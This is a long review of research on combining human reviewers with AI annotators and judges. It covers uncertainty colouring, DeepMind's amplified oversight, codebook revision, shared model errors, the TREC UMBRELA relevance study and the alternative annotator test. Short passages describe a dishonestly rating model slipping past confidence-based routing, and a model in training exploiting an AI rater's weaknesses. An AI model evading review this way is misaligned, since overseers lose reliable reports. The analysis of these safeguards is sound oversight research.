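Confidence scores did not help the fact-checkers, but in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a case in which showing reviewers how unsure an AI is did help. They randomly assigned 120 crowdworkers to two versions of an image-labelling task. Each person viewed 15 street scenes in which a detection model had drawn boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects, and adjusted any box that did not fit tightly. In one version, the colour of each box's border ranged from blue, where the model was sure of the box's position, to red, where it was unsure. The colour reflected the average uncertainty of the box's four edges, so it did not show which edge was doubtful.

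They measured quality by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, moving a square box of 100 by 100 pixels sideways by five pixels gives

95 × 100/(105 × 100) ≈ 90%.

The model's boxes scored an average of 86.9% against carefully redrawn ones. People without the colours raised this to 88.28%, a gain of about 1.4 percentage points, and people with the colours raised it to 88.98%, a gain of about 2.1 points. The colours also cut the average time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds.

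With the colours, people adjusted uncertain boxes more often and left more of the certain ones alone, whereas without them they mostly adjusted boxes that already fitted well. Quality improved mainly on images of medium difficulty and speed mainly on the hardest ones, while easy images showed no clear benefit in either. The evidence for better quality is fairly good, but the improvement across all images was no longer statistically significant once Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues accounted for the initial quality of the model's boxes. The evidence for greater speed is weaker and disappeared under a stricter test.

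Uncertainty was more useful here because it gave people new information. A street scene contains many boxes, and the colours showed which deserved attention. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers saw one sentence at a time, already selected for low confidence. Every sentence in the ten-way comparison had a confidence of 0.75 or less, so showing the score added little information.

The colours also marked which boxes to recheck without suggesting an answer. When people see a red border, they can look again and judge whether the box fits the car. A fact-checker who reads "accurate, confidence 65%" learns which answer the AI chose and that it is probably right, and has to do research to find out if it is wrong. But confidence scores may not have been the main cause of the harm, because fact-checkers who saw explanations and verdicts followed wrong verdicts about as often with a score as without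 one.

The image study does not show that marking uncertainty is better than hiding the AI's labels, because both groups started from the model's boxes. People also adjusted fewer of the blue boxes, which Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn could be automation bias if the model is wrongly confident. They suggest regularly asking people to inspect some low-uncertainty boxes. Colouring boxes also cannot flag objects the model missed. The study scored only the objects the model had found, so it did not measure whether people who concentrate on red boxes are more likely to overlook a pedestrian with no box.

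### DeepMind's case for combining people and AI

DeepMind's interest in human review goes beyond fact-checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match or exceed highly skilled people. Developers train and monitor such systems partly by having people judge their output, which becomes unreliable when people can no longer understand it. The report's example is a legal contract thousands of pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but if a second AI pointed out a flaw in a few lines, they could quickly judge whether the flaw was real.

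The report calls this approach amplified oversight and describes two ways to combine people and AI. One is to give human raters AI assistance, such as a critique of the answer they are rating. The other is to combine separate human and AI ratings, either by having both rate everything or by choosing a rater for each item. Both rely on people and AI having different strengths. Shah and colleagues also warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of involving a person. The problem was milder in the fact-checking experiment, where raters who saw verdicts and explanations still rejected some of the AI's errors.

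Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate on average. An AI rater may have weaknesses that people do not share, which a model in training could learn to exploit. People are also the authority on what they want, so an AI can only predict their preferences. And developers may not be able to trust an advanced model to rate other models honestly.

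Shi and colleagues provide some support for the first of these reasons. On their test items, people were slightly less accurate than either Sonnet or Gemini, but they shared fewer mistakes with each model than the two models shared with each other. Someone who always picked the right answer when one was available would have been right on 78–79% of the items when choosing between people and one model, compared with 75% when choosing between the two models. A second AI rater is therefore not a full substitute for people, even when it is more accurate than they are.

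The experiments give less support to debate, the form of assistance that Shah and colleagues at DeepMind say they will focus on most. In debate, two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers and a person judges between them. The researchers chose it largely for its theoretical properties. The fact-checking experiment was not a fair test of debate, because the AI had no training in it and the two sides never replied to each other. Even so, the experiment shows that presenting both sides is not enough to help a busy crowdworker.

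Routing by confidence is also a poor safeguard against the third concern, a model that rates dishonestly. Such a model could give the same false verdict in every sample, so its confidence would be 1 and the item would not be sent to people. A random audit is a better safeguard because the model cannot influence which items people check.

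## The tutoring transcripts project: experts label cases on which models disagree

If an AI annotator mislabels cases because the codebook is unclear, it is better to correct the codebook than the individual labels. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, by Zeyu He and colleagues, compared three ways of using experts to correct the codebook in a project that labels what tutors say to students in online mathematics lessons.

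The codebook defines 29 things a tutor might do, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain their reasoning. A thirtieth label covers everything else. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates wrote an initial version. They then spent six months labelling utterances, discussing their disagreements and refining the rules, and each estimated that the whole project took about 300 hours. The researchers went back to the initial version and tested whether a few hours of the experts' time could improve it as much.

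### Measuring disagreement between models

Six LLMs from six companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used the initial codebook to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. The researchers measured disagreement about each utterance by its normalized vote entropy:

D = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c) / log₂ n

p(c) is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all the models choose the same label and 1 if they all choose different ones. If three models choose "giving a hint" and three choose "prompting a correction", both shares are 1/2, the sum is 1 and D is 1/log₂ 6, or about 0.39. A five-to-one split gives a D of 0.25, and an even split among three labels gives 0.61.

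Vote entropy can reveal a mistake that a model repeats under every wording of a prompt. CoAnnotating's entropy misses such mistakes because it compares only one model's answers to reworded prompts. In an early test, the researchers had four models imitate each of the two experts. Changing the model altered the labels more than changing which expert it imitated.

They also gave each of the 30 labels a disagreement score, which is the average D of the utterances that at least one model gave that label, with each utterance weighted by the number of models that did so. The scores ranged from 0.19 for telling a student that an answer is correct to 0.64 for "revoicing".

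### Three ways to use the experts

In each method, the experts' input led to a revised codebook, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing most of the writing.

- **Editing:** GPT-5.6 Sol read contested utterances, along with the six models' labels and reasons, and proposed new text for the codebook. The experts accepted, rejected or edited each change.
- **Answering questions:** GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring ambiguities and wrote six questions about each label, for example on how to treat an utterance that does several things at once. The experts answered without seeing the transcripts, and the model revised the rules to fit their answers.
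- **Blind labelling:** The experts read contested utterances in context, chose a label for each from the whole codebook and wrote down their reasons. They did not see the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then revised the rules using the experts' labels and reasons.

Each method focused on 12 labels, six per expert. The researchers picked ten utterances per label for blind labelling, 120 in total, favouring those that introduced new rival labels.

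The same six models then used each codebook to label 4,032 other utterances, whose labels the experts had agreed on during their six months of work. The table shows how often the models' combined labels matched the experts'. The last column gives the weighted F1 score on the ten labels with the most disagreement.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F1 on high-disagreement labels |
|---|---|---|---|
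| Initial version | – | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| Revised by AI alone | none | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Editing | 0.9 hours | 53.7% | 0.346 |
| Answering questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Blind labelling | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.568 |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.429 |

The researchers tried two versions of editing and four of answering questions, and the table shows the best of each. The other version of editing scored 52.0%, below the initial codebook. Blind labelling had only one version, so its lead does not come from picking the best of several results.

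Blind labelling raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with 120 expert labels. Those labels could have fixed at most 120 of the 6,595 utterances, or less than 2%, if they had been used as direct corrections. If the improved codebook brought the same gain across all 6,595, relabelling them would produce a net increase of about 760 correct labels, and the increase would be larger for a larger collection.

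Even with the best codebook, more than a third of the labels differed from the experts'. A few of these may be defensible, because the experts recorded more than one label for 6.1% of the utterances and the test counted only the first. But a project that needs accurate labels for individual utterances would still have to review many of the labels.

### Why blind labelling may have worked better

The models' disagreement shows that a boundary is unclear, but not where the experts would draw it. When GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook alone, it had to guess where, and accuracy did not improve. In an earlier test on 586 utterances, three ways of revising the codebook without expert input gave accuracies of 48.7% to 51.5%, compared with 55.0% for the starting codebook.

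Experts who edit a proposed rule can correct a bad guess only if they notice it, and a well-written rule can look right until someone applies it to an awkward case. The anchoring that the MIT experiment found in labels may also affect rules. One expert spent only 26 minutes editing and changed 223 words, while the other spent 81 minutes and changed 1,293. Together, their edits raised accuracy by just 0.6 points over the AI's unedited version.

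In blind labelling, the experts decide the right label before anyone proposes a rule, and the AI then has to write a rule that fits their decisions. It may also be easier to judge a real utterance than to state a general rule. Both experts rated the mental effort of the question task at 7 out of 7, but rated blind labelling at 4 and 3. Both also gave blind labelling 7 out of 7 for letting them express what they already knew about the labels, compared with 3 and 5 for editing.

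### Other explanations for the result

The study cannot prove that blind labelling is the better method, because the three tasks differed in other ways. Editing took less than a third as long as either alternative, and might have produced better results with more time. The experts also did the tasks in a fixed order, one or two weeks apart, with editing first and blind labelling last. One expert reported that "the quality of my responses changed as I worked".

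The tasks also covered different labels. Editing covered the four labels with the most disagreement, four from the middle of the ranking and the four with the least, while the other two tasks used labels next to these in the ranking. Revising more labels also raised accuracy, from 58.0% to 60.5% when GPT-5.6 Sol used the experts' answers to revise 25 labels instead of 12. Blind labelling led to changes in 24 labels, while the experts edited only 12. This difference may explain some of blind labelling's advantage over editing, but not its advantage over the best version of answering questions.

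The comparison with the experts' own codebook is even less straightforward. The experts had finished that codebook before they started the three tasks, so they already had six months of experience when they did their three hours of blind labelling. A team that had just written its first codebook might gain much less from the same three hours.

The experts' codebook may also have been at a disadvantage. The experts wrote it largely for themselves, whereas an LLM wrote most of the revised text in the other codebooks, and LLMs may follow such text more easily. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the experts' final version would have tested this. The experts also did not update already agreed labels when they later changed the rules, so models may have lost points for following the newest rules.

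For selective review, the most important missing comparison is blind labelling of randomly chosen utterances. Without it, it is unclear how much of the gain came from selecting contested cases and how much from the experts' written reasons. Disagreement did identify difficult labels, since the F1 score with the initial codebook was 0.295 on the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.660 on the ten with the least. Selection therefore probably helped, but the study involved only two experts and one project.

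A score of 0.660 is still low, and those ten labels accounted for more than half of the test utterances. This suggests the models also made many mistakes where they disagreed little.

### Accepting labels when models agree

Some projects treat agreement between models as sufficient reason to accept a label. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used this approach to transcribe French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. The procedure has four steps:

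1. Two models from different companies read the same page and extract fields such as each doctor's name and address.
2. If the models give the same text for a field, the program accepts it. If not, a person looks at the page and both answers, and decides.
3. A different pair of models and another person process the page separately.
4. A final reviewer settles any field on which the two results differ.

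Yi tested the procedure on one page with 380 fields. The word error rate, roughly the share of words that are wrong, was between 4.4% and 14.1% for the individual models. It fell to 3.0% and 0.8% after a person reviewed the disagreements in each pair of models, and to 0.3% after the final review. The two people corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the final reviewer corrected 16. The final reviewer was one of those two people, so the last check was not fully independent.

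The argument for accepting answers on which two models agree is that the models rarely make the same mistake if their errors are independent. With error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, both would be wrong on at most 0.087 × 0.044 ≈ 0.4% of the fields. Multiplying this by the equivalent figure for the other pair gives about one error in 27,000 fields, but the tested page had two errors in 380.

Both errors came from unclear print that several models misread in the same way. In "Douvillé", three models missed a faint accent and the fourth left out the whole entry. The final reviewer also missed the accent. In "Taibout", three models mistook a hyphen at a line break for a letter and wrote "Taitbout", while the fourth wrote "Taihout". One pair of models therefore agreed on "Taitbout", and the person checking the other pair had to choose between two wrong spellings and chose "Taitbout" as well.

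Yi argues that showing people two conflicting answers reduces anchoring, because they cannot just accept a single suggestion. That is plausible, but seeing two answers may also lead people to assume that one of them must be right.

Yi then applied the procedure to 13,595 fields. The two people had to review only 12.4% and 14.4% of the fields, and the final reviewer corrected 7.2%. A check of 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models had agreed found no errors. But even if 4.9% of the agreed fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.4%, the project would have to check about 750 fields and find no errors. The pages were also easier than average, because Yi had left out the columns of text on which the models agreed least, keeping only 60 of the original 210.

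Transcription suits this method because there are many ways to misread a word, so two models that are both wrong will often give different answers, whereas on a yes-or-no label they would always agree. Agreement is also less reliable on harder tasks. *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three models to classify computer code and accepted their labels when all three agreed. The accepted labels were 99.1% accurate when the question was whether the code was JavaScript, 91.5% with five categories, and 83.6% when the models had to propose new categories.

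### How often models make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept as true:

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both models are wrong on 0.5% of the claims, so disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's mistakes. If ρ is 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' answers, both are wrong on 2.1%, and disagreement exposes only 57% of those mistakes. In the worst case, the weaker model shares every mistake of the better one and disagreement exposes none.

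Other studies confirm that models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, disagreement between them may therefore expose a smaller share of their mistakes, even if they make fewer.

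Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of n models is worth is roughly

n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

and with nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, this is about 2.2. However many models a project added, the total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, if the average correlation stayed the same.

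All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them. A project that sent people only the items on which the models disagreed would have had them label 681 items and still missed those 29 or so errors. Some of these may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the reference and included many items on which those people disagreed.

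Choosing models from different companies, as the tutoring project did, also has a limited effect on shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labelled product information, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models in the same family and 0.34 for models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar drop when they read the models' judgments from their internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, because the models' error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation. A project may therefore gain more by replacing a weak model with an accurate one than by looking for the most dissimilar models.

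### Mistakes that come from shared instructions

Models can also make the same mistake because they follow the same instructions. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, studied this by giving four models the same prompt and the same passages from 15,600 annual filings. The models looked for numerical limits in companies' debt agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings.

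Gun first changed one rule to count limits found in attached contracts as well as those in the main report. The share of filings in which a model found a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Someone monitoring only disagreement would hardly have noticed the rule's large effect on the results.

Two stronger models then read a sample of the filings in full, and Gun settled their disagreements. Of the filings in which all four original models had found no limit, an estimated 5% did contain one, or about 1% if only the plainest type of limit counts. The main sample included 16 such misses, all caused by rules that the four models shared. In eight, the prompt had not asked for that kind of clause, and in five, the program had not selected the relevant passage. The other three came from automatic checks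 that discarded formulas or quotations that did not match the text exactly.

The tutoring project has the same weakness. Vote entropy can reveal an unclear rule because the models apply it differently. But if a rule is clear and wrong, all six models may apply it the same way, so the experts will not see the utterances it affects.

Another study of mathematics tutoring, *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), shows that models can agree on a questionable reading. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic labeled why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts. Agreement between the models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the labels two researchers settled on was only 0.52 to 0.60. Taking the models' majority vote did not help.

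The models too often concluded that the student had misunderstood a mathematical idea. In one excerpt, the recording cut out before the student finished answering. The researchers decided there was too little information to judge, but all three models diagnosed a misunderstanding. The researchers' labels are open to doubt, since their agreement before discussion was only 0.59. Even so, they judged that 21% of the excerpts could not be diagnosed, while each model said so for only 9% or 10%, and a difference that consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

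A random audit can find such mistakes. Because the experts in the tutoring project did not know how the models had voted, the researchers could easily have included an audit by replacing 20 of the 120 contested utterances with randomly chosen ones on which all six models agreed. If 10% of the agreed labels were wrong, the 20 utterances would have an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. Twenty utterances are too few to estimate the error rate, but an expert's written reason for correcting even one label may show which rule needs to change.

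## Search relevance judgments: testing whether human review changes the result

Human review can correct hundreds of labels without changing a project's conclusion. A project can test whether review changes the conclusion by drawing it twice, once from the AI's labels and once from labels that people made or corrected. Researchers did this in a large 2024 evaluation of search systems and found no obvious benefit from involving people.

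### How relevance judgments rank search systems

To compare search systems, researchers run the same queries on all of them and have people, known as assessors, grade the documents the systems return. These grades are called relevance judgments. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the American standards institute NIST, uses a scale from 0 to 3 for some of its tasks. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but contains no answer, 2 if it contains an answer that may be unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and answers it.

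A program turns the grades into a score for each system. One common score, nDCG, gives more weight to passages near the top of the results. In its simplest form, the passage in position i contributes

grade/log₂(i + 1)

and the program divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order. If a query has only three passages and a system lists them with grades 3, 0 and 2, the sum is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order, 3, 2, 0, gives about 4.26, so the system scores 0.94. The version called nDCG@20 counts only the first 20 results. Another score, Recall@100, is the share of all known relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results.

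### The TREC 2024 comparison

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) studied only the search stage of TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and an LLM writes an answer from them. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each containing one system's results for 301 queries. The collection held 113 million passages, so assessors graded only a pool of the top 20 passages from each run.

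The AI annotator was UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a method that Microsoft developed for Bing. It gave GPT-4o the query, the passage and the four grades. *UMBRELA* (2024) had reported significant correlations with human judgments on TREC data from 2019 to 2023, but GPT-4o might have seen those judgments in training. The 2024 study reduced this risk with new queries from Bing's logs.

Upadhyay and colleagues compared four designs:

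- **Fully manual:** assessors graded the whole pool without AI (27 queries).
- **Filtering:** UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades (29 queries).
- **Post-editing:** UMBRELA removed the same kind of passages, and assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them (30 queries).
- **Fully automatic:** UMBRELA graded everything (all 301 queries).

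Filtering and post-editing cut the number of passages that assessors had to read by 38% and 41%.

To compare two rankings of the runs, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The 77 runs form 2,926 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means about 160 pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings.

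The table shows how closely rankings from UMBRELA's grades matched rankings from each process that involved people, on the same queries. The last column shows the average match when rankings are compared one query at a time.

| Process compared with UMBRELA | nDCG@20 | nDCG@100 | Recall@100 | nDCG@20, single queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.929 | 0.553 |
| Filtering | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.616 |
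| Post-editing | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.718 |

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the AI's grades can replace fully manual ones when used to rank search systems in evaluations like TREC's. The agreement depends on averaging over many queries. On a single query, roughly 22% of pairs of systems were in the opposite order from the fully manual ranking. The average τ for nDCG@20 was 0.77 across random sets of nine queries, compared with 0.89 for all 27.

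### Did the assessors improve the ranking?

High agreement between UMBRELA and the mixed designs does not show whether people improved the result, so Upadhyay and colleagues compared each ranking with the fully manual one, which they took as the standard. The rankings from filtering and post-editing were no closer to it than UMBRELA's, and the team concluded that adding people to an automatic process had no "obvious tangible benefits".

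However, the comparison was unfair to the mixed designs. UMBRELA and the fully manual process graded the same 27 queries, while filtering and post-editing covered other queries. A system can do well on one set of queries and badly on another, so the rankings would have differed somewhat even if the same person had graded everything. The mixed designs still did about as well as UMBRELA, which suggests that the assessors may have helped more than the result shows. Because UMBRELA had graded all the queries, the researchers could have compared its ranking on the filtering queries with the fully manual ranking on the other 27, which would have made any improvement by the assessors easier to see.

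The benefit was probably still small, because UMBRELA's ranking was already close to the manual one. No second assessor graded the same queries, so it is hard to judge how close it could have come. If rankings from two independent assessors would also have had a τ of about 0.9, UMBRELA did as well as a second person, and human review had nothing left to improve.

The post-editing results also suggest anchoring. In the fully manual design, assessors gave a 2 to about 43% of the passages that UMBRELA had graded 3. In post-editing, where they could see the 3, they lowered it to a 2 only about 30% of the time. On individual queries, post-edited grades agreed with UMBRELA's more closely than grades from filtering did, and those two designs differed only in whether assessors saw the AI's grades. The designs were tested on different queries, which could account for some of these differences.

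### How a ranking can be right when many labels are wrong

UMBRELA graded passages more leniently than the human assessors did. On the 27 fully manual queries, it gave a grade above 0 to an average of 225 passages per query, compared with 157 for the assessors. Assessors agreed with only about 30% of its 3s. Its grades were unreliable for judging whether a particular passage answered a query, but they produced a ranking of the systems similar to the one based on human grades.

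Generous grading does little harm to a ranking if it benefits every system equally. Suppose system A has 12 relevant passages in its top 20 and system B has 10. An AI judge accepts 90% of relevant passages and 30% of irrelevant ones. It counts

0.9 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 = 13.2 relevant passages for A,

0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 12 for B.

The judge mislabels almost a fifth of the passages, but A still comes first. If the judge instead marks half of B's irrelevant passages as relevant, B's count rises to 14 and B comes first. As with the estimates of a drug's side effects, the result depends on whether the errors are related to what is being compared.

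τ can also be high when the best systems are ranked wrongly, even though those are usually the systems researchers most want to compare. The top ten runs account for only 45 of the 2,926 pairs. If UMBRELA had ranked those ten in reverse order and everything else correctly, τ would still have been 0.97.

### Systems that resemble the judge or exploit it

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argued against replacing human assessors with AI in their 2024 paper, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. Ian Soboroff of NIST, who co-wrote the TREC study, had also argued against fully automatic judgments, though he was more open to designs that keep people involved.

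Communications of the ACM's *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, an opinion column, warns that an AI judge would probably favour systems built on the same or a similar LLM. If GPT-4o mistakes a passage about Eastern European ancestry for one about the American east coast, a search system that uses GPT-4o to rank its results may make the same mistake and get credit for it, while a system that avoids the mistake loses points. The column also points out that a system trained on an AI's judgments may never become better than that AI.

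Developers can also exploit an AI judge deliberately. UMBRELA is free to download, so a team could run it on the passages its system finds and put those with the highest grades first. The system would then score very well in an evaluation based on UMBRELA's grades, even where those grades were wrong. The TREC result offers little reassurance, because teams submitted their systems to an evaluation in which NIST's assessors traditionally set the standard. Teams might behave differently if they knew that UMBRELA's grades would determine the ranking.

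The column also warns that LLMs may be biased against underrepresented groups of users and may accept false information that fits the query. A passage claiming that lemons cure cancer is on topic for someone who asks whether they do, but a search engine should not recommend it.

The main reply to these objections is that people make mistakes too. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", a NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, while UMBRELA correctly graded it 0. An AI can also grade far more queries. UMBRELA graded all 301, while people graded 86 across the three designs that involved them, so UMBRELA's ranking depends less on the choice of queries. But extra queries reduce only random error, and would not correct any tendency of the judge to favour systems like itself.

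### Choosing what assessors should grade

The column argues that researchers should look for good ways to divide the work instead of asking whether AI can replace people. It sets out a spectrum with four levels:

- **Human judgment:** people make every decision, perhaps with simple aids such as highlighted keywords.
- **Model in the loop:** people decide with help from an LLM, for example by reading its summary of a long document.
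- **Human in the loop:** LLMs propose judgments and people accept, reject or choose between them, perhaps only when the models disagree or are unsure.
- **Fully automated:** LLMs decide everything.

Post-editing in the TREC study is an example of the third level. The column acknowledges that people tend to rely too much on machines at this level, and calls for research on which tasks need human input.

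Filtering sends people the passages that the AI considers relevant, whether or not it is sure. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, instead sent people the items on which AI models were unsure. The items were search clarifications, the questions and clickable options that a search engine shows when a query is ambiguous. Four models, including GPT-4o, rated each clarification and stated their confidence. A person reviewed it if the average confidence was low or the models' confidence scores differed widely. To set these thresholds, people first labelled part of the data, and 10% was enough.

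Tavakoli and Zamani report that this reduced human work by 24–45% with little loss of quality, so people still did more than half of the work. The ratings were subjective and the models' confidence was poorly calibrated, so a more accurate AI annotator on a clearer task would probably save more. The reference labels were crowdworkers' majority votes, which are also uncertain on such a subjective task.

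When comparing search systems, a passage is most worth checking if the AI judge is uncertain about its grade and the grade could change how the systems rank. If every system puts the same passage first, its grade raises or lowers all their scores together and cannot change their order. Assessors would learn more from grading uncertain passages that some systems rank highly and others do not. They would still need to check a random sample, in case the AI judge confidently favours one system.

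### The alternative annotator test

The TREC study compared rankings, while *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for the labels themselves. To pass, the AI has to represent the views of a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test doesn't require a fixed accuracy, which would be hard to choose for a task on which people disagree.

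The test has five steps:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the AI labels the same items.
2. Leave out one person, say Anna. For each item, find the share of the other people who chose Anna's label and the share who chose the AI's.
3. Calculate ρ_AI, the share of items on which the AI matched the others at least as well as Anna did, and ρ_Anna, the share on which Anna matched them at least as well as the AI did. Ties count towards both.
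4. Check whether ρ_AI is significantly higher than ρ_Anna − ε, where ε is an allowance for the cost of human labels. If so, the AI wins against Anna.
5. Do the same for each of the other people. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For ratings on a numerical scale, the test uses the distance between ratings instead of the share of matching labels.

The allowance makes it possible for an AI to pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, on the grounds that it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The test statistic for Anna is

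t = (ρ_Anna − ρ_AI − ε)/(s/√n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. (The difference is 1 if only Anna gets credit for an item, −1 if only the AI does, and 0 for a tie.) A strongly negative t favours the AI.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla mark 100 passages as relevant or irrelevant. On ten passages, all three agree and the AI gives the opposite label. On another six, Anna disagrees with the other two and the AI sides with them. The remaining 84 are ties when Anna is the person left out, so ρ_AI is 0.90 and ρ_Anna is 0.94. With s = 0.4, an allowance of 0.2 gives

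t = (0.94 − 0.90 − 0.2)/(0.4/√100) = −4.

The table gives the results for all three people.

| Person left out | AI closer to the others | Person closer to the others | t, ε = 0.2 | t, ε = 0.15 | t, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 10 | −4.0 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| Ben | 3 | 10 | −3.7 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Carla | 1 | 10 | −3.4 | −1.9 | −0.3 |

If the three are experts, the AI wins against all of them. If they are trained annotators, it wins against Anna and Ben but not Carla, and still passes. (A t of −1.9 would be significant in a single test, but the procedure sets a stricter limit because it tests three people.) If they are crowdworkers, the AI wins against nobody and fails. The labels are the same in each case, so the result depends heavily on the allowance the researchers think is fair.

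### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six LLMs on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, articles about climate change and images of skin lesions. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. With four labelled examples added to the prompt, at least one model also passed on a ninth, a set of ratings of AI-written summaries. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts compared chatbot conversations.

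No model was a safe choice for every task. GPT-4o passed on six of the ten datasets with the plain prompt. On the skin images, it beat none of the six annotators, while the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o mini beat four. Results also varied within a dataset, which a project could miss if it tested only the dataset as a whole. The models that could process images passed on features involving colour, such as a bluish glow, but had trouble with shape, such as an irregular border.

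The best model usually passed with fewer than 100 items when the allowance was 0.2, and typically needed 100 to 150 when it was 0.1. A good AI annotator can therefore fail because the sample is too small.

Calderon and colleagues' test was designed for data in which the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to projects in which different people label different items. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls too far. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. About 100 items were often enough. LLMs passed in about half of the real cases tested, and the result depended mainly on the task.

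### What passing the test cannot show

The alternative annotator test treats the majority label as correct, so it cannot detect a bias that the people share. In the example, the ten passages on which all three people disagreed with the AI counted against it every time. If those passages contained convincing but false medical claims, and the AI was right to reject them, it would have lost points for being more accurate. An AI that made the same mistake as the people would have lost none. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, an annotator that always gives the people's majority label gets the highest possible score.

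Using different annotators may help reveal a mistake that the AI and the original annotators share, if the bias behind it is not universal. Researchers can also compare the AI and ordinary annotators with a single expert, but the result then depends on that expert's judgment. The most direct way to find a shared mistake is to use items with independently established answers, like the planted errors in the Munich experiment. In each case, people must label without seeing the AI's answers, or the test becomes another case of circular evaluation.

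An AI may also pass because the people it has to beat are careless or unqualified. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could choose such people on purpose. They recommend reporting how well the people agreed and, if agreement is low, using an allowance below 0.1 and more items.

Passing also does not guarantee a correct ranking or estimate. An AI annotator could match the group on most passages, while its errors on the rest favour one search system. Conversely, UMBRELA's grades differed from the assessors' on many passages but produced a similar ranking. A project should test the ranking or estimate it intends to use.

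### Why validation has to be repeated

Each new task needs its own validation, even when the texts are the same. Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4's F1 score on one collection of political speeches was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another. Across their 27 tasks, the score ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. Revising the prompt usually helped only a little.

Their tests also showed which labels people might check first. On 20 of the 27 tasks, GPT-4 was better at finding the texts that belonged in a category than at leaving out the others. Having people review everything it put in the category would let them remove the ones that didn't belong. When GPT-4 labeled each text at least five times, it gave the same answer every time for about 85% of them. It was noticeably more accurate on these than on the rest.

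Time made less difference. Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 tasks seven months later, and average accuracy rose by only 0.007. But providers also replace their models, and a newer model is not necessarily better at a particular kind of judgment.

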